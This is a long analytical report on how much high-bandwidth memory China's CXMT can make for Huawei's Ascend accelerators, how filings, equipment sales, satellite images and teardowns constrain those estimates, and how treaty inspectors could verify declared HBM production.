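SemiAnalysis's forecast of 2 million stacks and Epoch AI's forecast are almost the same in gigabytes, although simply counting the stacks in finished accelerators makes Epoch's look half as large. The two forecasts are not independent, because Epoch's model uses SemiAnalysis's wafer estimates.

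The AI Frontiers forecast would require about 32,000 wafers a month throughout the year at these yields, more than Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to reach even in December. The annual total is close to the 360,000 wafers you get by multiplying the year-end rate by twelve. This may be a coincidence, since AI Frontiers published its forecast four months before those wafer estimates and may have assumed better yields. It called its own figures highly uncertain. The delays since February make 7 million stacks very unlikely.

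The forecasts also differ on packaging losses. At eight stacks each, two million stacks are enough for 250,000 910Cs. That is the lower end of Patel and colleagues' range, so their range makes no allowance for faulty packages. The same stacks would make 200,000 working accelerators with Epoch AI's packaging yield of 80%, or 175,000 with the 70% that AI Frontiers assumes.

Patel and colleagues also wrote that China could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of its wafer capacity. This is compatible with a forecast of 2 million because CXMT had plenty of DRAM wafers but lacked the equipment to turn most of them into HBM. Half of CXMT's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 132,000 wafers a month. By the formula, a year of production at that rate would give 29 million stacks of 16 GB, even at today's poor yields.

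### Which input matters most

Because the formula only multiplies and divides, a 10% error in any one yield changes the result by 10%, but some inputs are more uncertain than others. The table starts from the estimate of 220,000 950DTs in 2026 and varies one input at a time over an illustrative range.

| Input | Starting value | Range | 950DTs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT wafers started in time | 106,000 | 18,500 to 143,000 | 39,000 to 297,000 |
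| Wafer-test yield | 35% | 25% to 50% | 157,000 to 315,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | 75% | 60% to 90% | 181,000 to 259,000 |
| Density, in gigabits per mm² | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.18 | 179,000 to 248,000 |
| Stacking yield | 70% | 60% to 80% | 189,000 to 252,000 |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 70% to 90% | 193,000 to 248,000 |

The number of wafers affects the 2026 result by far the most. Its low value assumes production began in July, and its high value assumes the forecast growth with a lag of only three months. The high value gives a result almost eight times that of the low value. The wafer-test yield has the next largest effect, a factor of two.

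Errors in different inputs partly cancel if they are independent. The usual way to combine errors that multiply is to square the logarithm of each high-to-low ratio, add the squares and take the square root, which gives the logarithm of the combined ratio. By this method, the six ranges together span a factor of about nine. If an analyst knew exactly how many wafers CXMT had started and when, the other five ranges would span a factor of about 2.5.

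Analysts can replace the two HBM yields with a single figure for the whole process. If the reported 20% to 30% is such a figure, it gives between 180,000 and 270,000 accelerators, a narrower range than the one from the wafer-test yield alone. If it covers only stacking, a yield of 25% would give only 79,000. Finding out what the reported yield measures would be more useful than refining the density or the packaging yield.

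The table omits memory per accelerator because Huawei chooses it and it appears on the data sheet, but it has a large effect on output. Epoch AI assumes that all 950DTs made in 2026 are the 96 GB version, partly because CXMT is more likely to be able to make eight-high stacks in volume than twelve-high ones. If Huawei made only the 144 GB version, with twelve-high stacks and the 59% stacking yield, output would fall from 220,000 accelerators to about 124,000. The extra memory alone would reduce output to about 147,000, and the lower stacking yield accounts for the rest of the fall.

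Once CXMT starts about the same number of HBM wafers every month, the lag and the difference between a year-end rate and an average will hardly matter. The wafer-test yield will then be the largest uncertainty, and it may change quickly. If it rose from 35% to 60%, output would grow by 71% without additional wafers or equipment.

### The wafers behind 10,000 hidden accelerators

Running the formula backwards gives the number of wafers a manufacturer would have to hide to supply undeclared accelerators. A useful test case is 10,000 950DTs, slightly more than the 8,192 chips in Huawei's largest planned system for 2026. On paper, they would have about as much computing power as 5,000 Nvidia H100s, which date from 2022.

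1. Ten thousand accelerators with 96 GB each contain 960,000 GB.
2. At a packaging yield of 80%, the packaging plant needs 1.2 million GB, or 50,000 stacks of 24 GB.
3. At an overall HBM yield of 24.5%, CXMT has to start with 4.9 million GB of memory on its wafers.
4. With 1,200 GB on each wafer, that takes about 4,100 wafers.

At the end of 2026 CXMT should be starting about 350,000 wafers a month, so 4,100 wafers would be 1.2% of one month's starts or 0.1% of a year's. They would stand out more among HBM wafers. At 30,000 HBM wafers a month, they would be about 14% of one month's starts or 1.1% of a year's.

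A manufacturer could also declare every wafer but understate its yield. Suppose CXMT processes 360,000 HBM wafers in a year, with a true overall yield of 24.5%. If it reported 24.2%, it would hide 1.2 million GB of memory, again enough for 10,000 accelerators. Understating the yield by one percentage point would hide enough for 36,000. Outside estimates of the yield currently differ by ten percentage points.

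Better yields would make hidden production easier, because the memory for each accelerator would take fewer wafers. If CXMT reached the 70% yield that Reuters reported for SK Hynix, and that figure covers the whole process, memory for the same 10,000 accelerators would take only about 1,400 wafers.

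## Testing the estimate against filings, equipment sales and teardowns

Every figure used so far for CXMT's wafers and yields is an outside estimate. But CXMT publishes accounts, and analysts can examine its suppliers, its buildings and Huawei's finished chips without CXMT's consent. Most of this evidence gives an upper limit on some quantity or shows where a part came from, and none of it gives a count of HBM stacks.

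### Output and capacity in the accounts

CXMT reports in its draft prospectus of 30 December 2025 that it used 85.45% of its capacity in 2022, 87.06% in 2023, 92.46% in 2024 and 94.63% in the first half of 2025. It does not report the capacity itself, so converting these percentages into wafers requires an outside estimate. If capacity were 265,000 wafers a month, the unused 5% would be about 14,000 wafers, almost three times what Wang and colleagues think CXMT had set aside for HBM at the end of 2025. The utilisation figures are therefore too coarse to test the HBM estimate.

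The purchasing tables are more useful. They list CXMT's annual spending on silicon wafers for production and an index of the price it paid. Dividing the spending by the price index shows how the number of wafers it bought changed. The table compares this with CXMT's electricity and water use, with 2022 set to 100 and the first half of 2025 doubled to estimate the full year.

| Year | Silicon wafers bought | Electricity | Water |
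|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2023 | 124 | 144 | 137 |
| 2024 | 197 | 234 | 216 |
| 2025 (first half, doubled) | 174 | 303 | 275 |

Electricity use, water use and wafer purchases rise together until 2024. In 2025 electricity use rises by 30% and water use also rises, but wafer purchases fall by 12%. CXMT was probably using up wafers it had bought earlier, since a factory that started fewer wafers would be unlikely to need so much more power. New buildings and more complicated manufacturing steps may account for some of the extra electricity.

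CXMT spent 352 million yuan on wafers in the first half of 2025. An analyst who knew the price of a wafer could work out how many it bought. At an illustrative 300 yuan each, that spending would buy about 196,000 a month, and at 400 yuan about 147,000. This is a good independent check on total wafer starts, but it can't show how many were for HBM, because HBM and ordinary DRAM use the same blank wafers.

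Market share is a worse guide to output because it measures revenue, which depends on price as well as volume. CXMT put its share of world DRAM sales at 3.97% in the second quarter of 2025. Its final prospectus of July 2026 gave 7.67% for the fourth quarter, according to Chen (2026) in *Chinese chipmaker CXMT set to list in Shanghai*. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT's average price rose by 63% in the third quarter and by another 68% in the fourth.

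### A prospectus without HBM

Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the prospectus. CXMT divides DRAM into DDR, LPDDR, graphics memory and "other new high-end memory", where HBM would belong. CXMT's list of packaging technologies includes several ways of stacking and mounting chips but not TSVs.

CXMT planned to spend 20.5 billion yuan of its IPO proceeds on upgrading its production lines and DRAM technology, and 9 billion on longer-term research. The plan included no separate HBM project. Li (2026), in *CXMT IPO leaves HBM off the funding list*, took this as a sign that CXMT was putting ordinary memory ahead of a rapid move into HBM. That reading fits the much higher profits on ordinary memory in 2026.

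However, it is weak evidence that CXMT has no HBM programme. CXMT had reportedly sent HBM3 samples to Huawei by the time of the draft, and it had good reason not to draw the US government's attention to them. A general budget for upgrading production lines could also pay for TSV tools.

### The revenue bound

Wang and colleagues put CXMT's 2025 revenue at about $8.6 billion, of which roughly 99% came from DDR and LPDDR. If all of the remaining 1% were HBM, and CXMT sold it at the $15 per GB that Epoch AI assumes for smuggled memory, the calculation would be:

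- 1% of $8.6 billion = $86 million
- $86 million ÷ $15 per GB = 5.7 million GB
- 5.7 million GB ÷ 16 GB per stack = about 360,000 stacks

That would be enough for about 36,000 Ascend 910Cs after packaging losses. The true number is probably well below this limit, because the remainder also includes research services, photomasks and manufacturing for other chip designers.

The limit is close to what the wafer model predicts. If CXMT's HBM wafer starts grew steadily from almost nothing to 5,000 a month during 2025, and a stack takes three months to make, about 17,000 wafers would have become stacks by the end of the year. At the modelled yields, those wafers would produce 310,000 stacks of 16 GB, or 5 million GB in total. But this match does little to confirm the model, because Wang and colleagues used the filings to arrive at their wafer estimate, and the accounts would also fit HBM sales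 of zero.

Rounding also matters, because "roughly 99%" could mean anything from 98.5% to 99.5%, which would put the limit anywhere from 180,000 to 540,000 stacks. Subtracting the published amounts is safer. Deloitte's audit report lists 60.23 billion yuan in DDR and LPDDR sales for 2025, and the broker's note *长鑫科技重启 IPO* (苏, 2026) gives total revenue as 61.80 billion. The difference is 1.56 billion yuan, or 2.5%. The 99% is probably a share of revenue from CXMT's main business, which is slightly smaller than its total revenue.

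| Revenue outside DDR and LPDDR | At $7.50 per GB | At $15 per GB | At $30 per GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (about $86 million) | 720,000 stacks | 360,000 stacks | 180,000 stacks |
| 2.5% (about $218 million) | 1.8 million stacks | 910,000 stacks | 450,000 stacks |

CXMT might charge Huawei a low price, perhaps under government pressure, and may give samples away, so the same revenue could represent more stacks. It would represent fewer if the price were high, and Chinese buyers were paying far more than $15 per GB on the grey market by late 2026.

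Unsold memory does not appear in revenue. CXMT's inventory grew from 18.5 billion yuan at the end of 2024 to 26.1 billion in June 2025. In the first half of 2025 it sold 89.3% as much DDR and LPDDR as it made, measured by storage capacity, down from 97.9% in 2024. If 1% of the June inventory by value were HBM, at $15 per GB, that would be about 150,000 stacks. The accounts do not break down the inventory finely enough to check how much of it is HBM.

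Sales through related companies could also invalidate the bound, though CXMT's partial ownership of its factories is less of a concern. Its accounts include all the revenue of its second Hefei company and its Beijing company because it controls more than 70% of the votes in each, despite having only about a 31% economic interest. The companies that package its chips are separate. CXMT sells small numbers of uncut DRAM wafers, mainly to makers of memory modules. If it also sold HBM wafers and the buyer stacked the chips, its revenue would include only the price of the wafers.

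In the model, one wafer supplies 294 GB of usable HBM, worth about $4,400 as finished stacks at $15 per GB. If CXMT sold the wafer for $2,000 instead, the same revenue would represent 2.2 times as much memory.

CXMT could also record HBM under another heading. If it counted standard HBM as part of its DDR business, the bound would not hold. Huawei-designed memory could count as contract manufacturing, which belongs in the remainder. But there is a more ordinary explanation for contract manufacturing, since GigaDevice, a chip designer controlled by CXMT's chairman, is a major customer. CXMT also says it stopped making its "own" DDR4 in late 2024, which suggests that it may still make DDR4 for others.

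CXMT's customer list is not enough to establish who uses its memory. The company identifies most of its largest customers only by letter, including C and D, which first entered the top five in the first half of 2025 with about 11% of sales each. Distributors handled 73% of sales in that period, so even a complete list of direct customers would leave out many of the final users.

### Why the bound weakens in 2026

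CXMT's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 50.8 billion yuan, nearly as much as in all of 2025. Most of the growth came from higher prices. Wang and colleagues estimate that, compared with the previous quarter, CXMT shipped only 11% more memory but charged 57% more for it.

They think 2026 revenue could exceed $50 billion. One percent of that would be $500 million, or 33 million GB at $15 per GB, which is enough for about 2.1 million stacks of 16 GB. This is almost as much as CXMT would have to make for Epoch AI's forecast of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. A statement that 99% of revenue came from ordinary memory would have set a fairly strict limit on HBM output in 2025, but in 2026 it could not rule out even the optimistic forecasts.

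The accounts also come out months after the periods they cover. The draft prospectus covered the period to June 2025 and came out six months later. The audited figures for 2025 followed in May 2026. CXMT's unaudited summary of its half-year report, *2026 年半年度报告摘要* (2026), came out at the end of August. If CXMT begins limited production of HBM3E in late December, as one of Reuters' sources expected, most of the first sales will fall in the 2027 accounts.

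### Equipment sales

Equipment sales can signal new production earlier than company accounts can, because machines arrive before production begins. The useful sales are of machines for the steps that HBM adds to ordinary DRAM production.

| Step | Some of the suppliers | Other products that need the same tools |
|---|---|---|
| Etching TSVs | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Naura | Image sensors, interposers |
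| Filling TSVs with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, ACM Research | Ordinary chip wiring, interposers |
| Attaching carrier wafers and thinning | EV Group, SUSS MicroTec, Disco | Image sensors, power chips |
| Stacking dies | Hanmi, ASMPT, Besi | Processors and other advanced packages |

Many of these suppliers are listed companies that publish their sales in China, but the totals combine many customers and products. For example, Besi, a Dutch maker of machines that attach and bond dies, has Chinese customers that also package chips for phones, cars and computers, and some of the plants it supplies in China belong to foreign companies. Besi is best known for hybrid bonding, which joins copper contacts directly without bumps, whereas both stacking methods that CXMT is thought to use rely on bumps. A rise in Besi's Chinese revenue would therefore be only weak evidence of HBM production.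 Orders for Hanmi's machines would be more informative, because the South Korean company specialises in bonding HBM.

An HBM line also needs few bonding machines. At the forecast rate of 30,000 HBM wafers a month, with 210 good dies on each, CXMT and its partners would have to stack 6.3 million dies a month. If a bonding machine places 500 dies an hour and runs for 600 hours a month, 21 machines would be enough. At $2 million each, they would cost $42 million.

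Etching would need even fewer machines. At 7 micrometres a minute, the speed named in the American export rule, a hole 50 micrometres deep takes about seven minutes. Allowing ten minutes per wafer, including handling, one etching chamber could process 3,600 wafers a month, so nine chambers would be enough. Real lines also need spare machines and include slower supporting steps, but the number of machines would still be small compared with the rest of the factory. CXMT's production machinery had cost 203 billion yuan by June 2025, and the 21 bonding machines would add about 0.15% to that.

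A purchase of this size could show up in a supplier's records of individual deliveries, but probably not in its published regional totals. CXMT also stockpiled tools in 2024, so the supplier may have recorded the sale of machines installed in 2026 two years earlier. A fall in imports could mean that CXMT is drawing on this stock, has switched to Chinese suppliers such as Naura, or has slowed down.

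Purchases of materials that the process uses up, such as the adhesive for carrier wafers, would follow output more closely than purchases of machines, since CXMT has to keep restocking. This is why the South Korean report in April that CXMT had ordered only enough supplies for HBM samples was useful.

### Satellite images

CXMT has three factories in Hefei and Beijing, according to Gasgoo's *CXMT Unveils the Aggressive Expansion of Domestic Memory Chips*, and is building in Shanghai. Commercial satellites can photograph all these sites within days, and a series of images shows when builders cleared the ground, closed the roof and installed cooling equipment.

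The state of construction can rule out some forecasts. Wang and colleagues expect the first phase of the Shanghai site to begin production in 2027, and they think the finished site could process more than 400,000 wafers a month. If the building had no roof at the start of 2027, it could not contribute much that year, because workers would still have to fit out the clean rooms and install the machines.

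CXMT's property records make the satellite images easier to interpret. The main production building in Hefei has a registered floor area of 329,000 m², and dividing that by the roof area visible in the images gives a rough number of floors. The records also list a lease on about 160,000 m² in Feixi, a county next to the city, for the subsidiary that tests CXMT's chips.

A finished building shows how much production might fit inside, but its clean rooms may be half empty. Roof heat, steam from cooling towers and electricity use suggest that a factory is running, but ordinary DRAM needs the same cooling as HBM. Nine etching chambers would fit into an existing clean room without any change visible in satellite images.

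Two packaging companies, Peyton and Xinfeng, already operate next to CXMT's plant in Hefei, and Xinfeng gets more than 99% of its revenue from CXMT. If either company stacked HBM, the wafers might only have to cross a street, and the work might be harder to spot than in a new, separate building. Xinfeng's accounts would probably reveal more about a new stacking line than overhead images of its plant.

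### Teardowns

A laboratory can take apart a finished accelerator and identify who made its memory. Epoch AI cites a teardown of Huawei's Ascend 910C that found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. The teardown is direct evidence that Huawei used foreign memory, and it agrees with the trade estimates discussed earlier. The SK Hynix stacks also support the view that Samsung was not the only source.

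In a teardown, technicians usually X-ray the package first to count the dies in each stack. They then open it, read the markings on the dies and cut through one to examine the TSVs and memory cells. Each manufacturer lays out its cells differently, so technicians can often identify the maker even if someone has removed the markings. They can also measure the area and capacity of each die. For a CXMT stack, these measurements would replace the assumption, borrowed from SK Hynix, that a die stores 0.16 gigabits per mm².

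Dating the memory is harder, because neither the markings on a die nor the date code on the package shows when the stack entered China. The die markings usually show when engineers finished the design, and the date code shows when someone assembled the accelerator. A Samsung stack in a 910C assembled in late 2025 could have come from the legal purchases of December 2024 or from smugglers. Samsung could probably determine which if the stack still had a readable serial number.

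Wang and colleagues write that some foreign HBM may also be removed from partly assembled imports. A laboratory might find traces of the earlier solder on such a stack.

One accelerator also reveals little about the others. If a laboratory examines n randomly chosen chips and all of them contain foreign memory, the largest share of chips with domestic memory that would be consistent with this, at 95% confidence, is:

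1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For one chip this is 95%, so the result rules out almost nothing. For 10 chips it is 26%, and for 100 it is 3%. The eight stacks inside one 910C do not count as eight independent samples, because they probably came from the same delivery. Chips that reach foreign laboratories are not a random sample either, because they are more likely to be early units or units resold by smaller customers.

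Tearing down even a modest number of Ascend 950DTs would be very informative. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 implies that about three-quarters of them contain domestic HBM and the rest contain smuggled HBM. With 20 randomly chosen chips, a laboratory could estimate the domestic share to within about 19 percentage points. If only five of the 20 contained domestic memory, Epoch's estimated split would be very hard to defend.

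Serial numbers might help estimate total output. During the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated German tank production from the serial numbers on captured tanks. If Huawei numbers its chips in order from 1, and the highest number in a random sample of k chips is m, a good estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. With 20 chips and a highest number of 95,000, the estimate would be about 99,750. Huawei could defeat this method by numbering its chips at random.

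### Who makes Huawei's memory

Huawei sells the memory in its newer accelerators under its own names, HiBL for the 950PR and HiZQ for the 950DT. Downing notes that Huawei does not say who makes it.

CXMT or XMC may be supplying small quantities, which would be enough for the first clusters. Huawei may also be putting its own name on stacks made by Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei reportedly plans to rely on those companies' memory for its next flagship, so its brand on a stack is poor evidence that a Chinese company made it.

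A teardown of a 950DT could show which of these explanations is right for that chip, and a teardown of a 950PR could show whether its memory has TSVs. If the 950DT's stacks were foreign, an analyst who had credited them to CXMT would have to lower the estimate of domestic output and raise the estimate of smuggling by the same amount, but the number of accelerators would not change. If the stacks came from CXMT, the teardown would show that some of CXMT's stacks work, but not how many others had failed.

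Yield is the largest gap in the evidence, because failed dies and stacks do not appear separately in sales, equipment deliveries, satellite images or finished chips.

| Evidence | Quantity it constrains | Delay | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation and purchases of silicon, power and water | Total wafer starts | 2 to 6 months | Does not separate HBM from ordinary DRAM |
| Revenue outside DDR and LPDDR | Most HBM that CXMT could have sold in a year | 2 to 6 months | Unknown price, unsold stock, HBM under another heading |
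| Sales of TSV and stacking tools | Most HBM wafers the tools could process | Often months ahead of output | Stockpiled and Chinese tools, other uses |
| Satellite images | Total factory space and earliest start date | Days to weeks | Empty buildings, no view of what the factory makes |
| Teardown of one accelerator | Maker, die size and design of its memory | Months after the chip goes on sale | One chip may not represent the rest |
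| Teardowns of many accelerators | Share with domestic memory | Longer, because samples are hard to get | The sample may not be random |

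## Inspecting declared memory production on site

Outsiders can only estimate the yield of CXMT's HBM, but the company has the real figures in its factory records. Inspectors inside the plant could read those records and check them against the wafers, dies and stacks. No current agreement gives inspectors that access, and published proposals for AI treaties include little detail on how to count memory.

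### Published proposals

The most relevant treaty text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of AI training runs. A technical body would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre.

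Article VI of the draft lists HBM fabrication among the activities to monitor, along with logic dies, testing, packaging and assembly. Where monitoring is not feasible or not yet in place, AI chip production has to stop until the technical body accepts the monitoring arrangements. The coalition's Executive Council, which would at first include only the United States and China, could also cap yearly AI chip production.

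The draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that nobody has written yet. The annex would also define "production facility", and that definition would affect how much of CXMT's output a monitoring dispute could stop. Analysts expect HBM to take about 30,000 of the company's 350,000 monthly wafer starts at the end of 2026. If "facility" means the TSV and stacking lines, a dispute would stop only the HBM. If it means the whole factory, a dispute could also stop the other 91% of CXMT's wafers, most of which become memory for phones and computers.

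In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) rate inspection and continuous monitoring of chip factories as highly feasible and achievable in less than a year. These measures would include human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. They focus on factories mainly because fewer than 20 make the most advanced AI chips, whereas missing chips are hard to find.

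A "high" rating means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle. The rating also assumes that political will is as strong as it was in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that governments could easily supply the thousands of people some measures need. Scher and Thiergart call these assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of their ratings.

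*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates factory inspections only "medium", meaning they would take significant effort to put into practice. Scher worked on both assessments, so the lower rating probably reflects a different scale more than a change of mind. The paper gives a "high" rating to verifying that a factory has shut down, since satellites and electricity meters can help confirm it. Those methods would work if CXMT closed a whole plant, but not if it stopped making HBM and kept making DDR5 in the same building.

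Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors use a factory's floor area or its number of lithography machines to estimate its maximum output. Inspectors could also examine a sample of chips partway through production. At CXMT, an estimate based on lithography machines would cover all DRAM, not just high-bandwidth memory, so counting TSV etching machines would be more useful.

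Scher and Thiergart also propose a chain of custody, in which each company documents how it stores parts and passes them on. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes tracing every exported AI chip this way as infeasible, because chips pass through many resellers and jurisdictions, and recommends tracing a random sample. Complete records are more realistic for HBM stacks, which probably pass through fewer companies on their way to a packaging plant.

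Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that only three included factory inspections. They argue that monitoring production is feasible partly because just three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make HBM. That list omits CXMT and the other Chinese producers, which an agreement with China would most need to cover. Scher and colleagues similarly write that two or three companies dominate HBM, though they acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain.

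### What CXMT would declare

None of these proposals includes a method for counting HBM, but the production steps suggest one. Each month, CXMT would declare:

- the DRAM wafers that entered TSV formation
- the base dies that it received
- the stacks that it built, and how many passed the final test
- the wafers, dies and stacks that it scrapped
- its shipments and their recipients
- its closing stock, including unfinished work

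Counting DRAM wafers at the start of the line would not be enough, because wafers for HBM and DDR5 look the same there. A 1% error in a count of 350,000 wafers would be 3,500 wafers, or almost 12% of those meant for HBM.

TSV formation is the first major step in making HBM that ordinary DDR5 skips, so it is a better place to count wafers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) suggests fitting chipmaking machines with instruments that record how much they produce. A sensor on a TSV etching machine could count wafers without recording CXMT's settings. Some large server modules also contain DDR5 dies stacked with TSVs, so CXMT would have to declare those wafers separately. Inspectors could recognise these wafers under a microscope because they have far fewer vertical connections than HBM.

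Inspectors can also count base dies. Every stack has exactly one, whether it holds eight memory dies or twelve, so if CXMT has 270,000 base dies, it can build at most 270,000 stacks, whatever the yield of its memory wafers. If an outside foundry such as Nexchip makes the base dies, the foundry's sales records should show how many CXMT bought.

This count depends on the supplier being independent of CXMT. The Hefei authorities back both Nexchip and CXMT, and the two companies could agree on false figures. CXMT could also secretly buy base dies from another foundry, and it would not need many. Memory for 10,000 hidden 950DTs would take 50,000 good 24 GB stacks, or about 71,000 base dies at a stacking yield of 70%. If each base die is as large as a 24-gigabit memory die, about 400 fit on a wafer. If 90% of them work, CXMT would need about 200 wafers of base dies, compared with about 4,100 memory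 wafers.

Each finished stack would also need a serial number. The HBM industry standard already provides for an electronic record inside each stack of its maker, production week, height and serial number. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not stop a determined cheat, and they expect more secure identifiers for AI chips to take one to three years. CXMT could, for example, give two stacks the same number, declare one and hide the other. Inspectors would discover this only if they saw both, so they should check the numbers again at the packaging plant.

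Inspectors could check a random sample of stacks instead of every one. If 1% of the entries on CXMT's list were false, a random sample of 299 would include at least one false entry with 95% probability. Inspectors could test the capacity and speed of the sampled stacks and X-ray a few to count the dies, since declaring a twelve-high stack as eight-high would conceal a third of its memory.

CXMT could still claim that a missing stack had just left the building. To prevent this excuse at data centres and warehouses, Baker suggests a minimum holding period for chips, similar to a system that nuclear inspectors use. Under such a rule, CXMT would record each batch in a log it could not alter as soon as the batch passed the final test, then keep the batch for a few days. Inspectors who arrived unannounced could then check the log against the stacks on the shelves.

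### A month's balance

In a hypothetical month, 10,000 HBM wafers with 600 dies each enter TSV formation, and the amount of unfinished work stays the same. At a wafer-test yield of 35%, CXMT gets 2.1 million good memory dies, enough for 262,500 eight-high stacks. Counting the base dies should give the same number of stacks.

| Entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Opening stock of base dies | 40,000 |
| Base dies received | +270,000 |
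| Base dies damaged before stacking | −2,500 |
| Closing stock of base dies | −45,000 |
| **Stacks built** | **262,500** |
| Stacks that passed the final test, as declared | −170,000 |
| **Failed stacks that should be in the scrap store** | **92,500** |

The declared figures imply a stacking yield of 64.8%. If the yield was 70% in previous months, inspectors would expect about 183,750 good stacks, 13,750 more than CXMT declared. After packaging losses, the difference would be enough for 2,750 accelerators with four stacks each.

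The declared output could reflect either an accurately reported bad month or the theft of 13,750 stacks. A badly adjusted bonding machine can ruin thousands of stacks before anyone notices, so a new production line could easily lose five percentage points of yield in a month. Random variation alone cannot explain a gap of this size, because the total would typically vary by only a few hundred stacks if each one passed or failed independently.

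Counting the failed stacks would help settle the question. The scrap store should hold 92,500 if the yield really fell to 64.8%, but only 78,750 if it stayed at 70% and CXMT secretly shipped the extra stacks. Inspectors would also have to test a sample of the scrap, since CXMT could fill the gap with dummies, or label working stacks as failures and remove them later.

CXMT would therefore have to keep its failed stacks until inspectors had checked them and watched them being destroyed. Article V of the MIRI draft has a similar rule for finished AI chips. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body has arranged for its destruction to be certified, and nobody may salvage parts from it without permission.

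The table would still balance if CXMT had built extra stacks with base dies from an undeclared supplier. CXMT would need about 157,000 more memory dies to get 13,750 more good stacks, or 2.6% of the 6 million dies on the month's wafers. It could hide those dies by declaring a wafer-test yield of 35% when the true figure was 37.6%.

To catch this, inspectors could choose wafers at random and watch CXMT test them again before cutting. If yields typically vary by ten percentage points from wafer to wafer, inspectors would need a sample of about 130 wafers to reliably detect a difference of 2.6 points. Smaller discrepancies would take longer to detect. Honest errors should sometimes make output look too high and sometimes too low, so a small shortfall that recurred every month would be suspicious.

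### Who would have to declare

HBM production in China involves many companies, and their roles change. The duty to declare should therefore depend on what a site does, regardless of who owns it. It could apply to any site that forms TSVs in DRAM wafers, makes base dies for HBM, stacks memory dies or tests finished stacks.

CXMT's second Hefei company and its Beijing company would each file a declaration, so that wafers could not go unaccounted for between the two. New plants would have to be added to the list of sites early. According to Notebookcheck, CXMT builds its clean rooms in 12 months, about half the usual time, so a yearly list could miss a plant until it was almost ready. Counterpoint Research's *CXMT’s blockbuster debut in Shanghai sets stage for next test* (2026) describes the company's new Shanghai factory as geared to AI chips, including HBM.

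CXMT's parent, Innotron, has also planned a $2.4 billion packaging plant in Shanghai for stacking memory with TSVs. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese memory maker gets $2.4 billion to build HBM for AI processors* gives the plant's planned capacity as 30,000 units a month. If a unit is a wafer, the plant could handle all the HBM analysts expect CXMT to be making at the end of 2026. If a unit is a finished 16 GB stack, it could handle the output of only about 1,600 wafers a month. A declaration form would therefore have to define the units used to report capacity.

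In Wuhan, XMC would have to declare its production, and YMTC might have to as well. YMTC is China's largest maker of flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) reports that YMTC intends to use about half of a new plant for DRAM and is working on HBM with TSVs. At full capacity, that half would process about 50,000 wafers a month, more than CXMT's expected HBM capacity at the end of 2026. Borecraft is a blog, so this is weak evidence, but TrendForce has also relayed a Reuters report that YMTC was considering making DRAM.

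YMTC might instead help CXMT with stacking. Tom's Hardware discusses a possible partnership based on YMTC's long experience of bonding whole wafers together before cutting them. If the two companies made HBM this way, inspectors would have no loose base dies to count, so they would have to count base-die wafers and multiply by the number of dies on each.

Packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu would declare any wafers, dies or stacks they handled. Mujtaba reports that JCET has also designed its own HBM3E but cannot manufacture it. The contractor that made it would declare the production, and JCET would declare what it received. Huawei should declare its stock and purchases under its own brand names, since it presents the memory in the 950PR as developed in-house.

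Having so many companies involved creates more places to divert memory, but also more records to compare. Each transfer should appear twice, once as a shipment and once as a receipt. If CXMT declared 10,000 wafers sent for stacking and the packaging company declared 9,900 received, inspectors would know to investigate that transfer. To hide the loss, both companies would have to falsify their records in the same way.

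None of these measures would find an undeclared plant. Baker notes that the international nuclear inspection system originally concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and that Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments later gave inspectors wider powers. The MIRI draft allows a country to demand a "challenge inspection" of a site it finds suspicious, and an HBM agreement would need such inspections too.

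### Secrecy and sanctions

CXMT would have good reasons to object to inspections. Inspectors might learn how it etches TSVs or bonds dies, and Chinese officials might fear that the United States would use what inspectors saw to choose targets for sanctions.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a partial precedent for inspecting memory production. For 13 years, American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet, later Russian, missile plant at Votkinsk, while their counterparts monitored one in Utah. Scher and colleagues describe how inspectors could weigh vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some of them, but could not enter the plants. Votkinsk went on making a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, much as CXMT would go on making DDR5 alongside HBM.

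HBM is much easier to carry out of a factory than a missile. The 50,000 stacks needed for 10,000 hidden accelerators weigh about 9 kilograms and, without their protective trays, take up about 4 litres. Gate checks would still be useful, but inspectors would also need access to a few places inside, mainly the TSV machines, the base-die store, the final test area and the scrap store. CXMT could close off the rest of the plant and cover control screens.

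Wasil and colleagues similarly suggest protecting trade secrets by letting inspectors see only as much as they need. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* recommends neutral verifiers and ways of sharing data that protect privacy. It is about whether buyers can trust a chip's hardware, but the same measures could help here.

Limiting inspectors' access could protect CXMT's methods but not its yield, which they could calculate from the number of dies used and stacks produced. If 6 million memory dies went in and 170,000 good eight-high stacks came out, the overall yield was 22.7%. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that new tools could make AI agreements verifiable without exposing the secrets of states or companies. For HBM, a sealed computer that both sides had examined could take in the figures and display only the size of any discrepancy. But inspectors would need the figures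 themselves to investigate a discrepancy.

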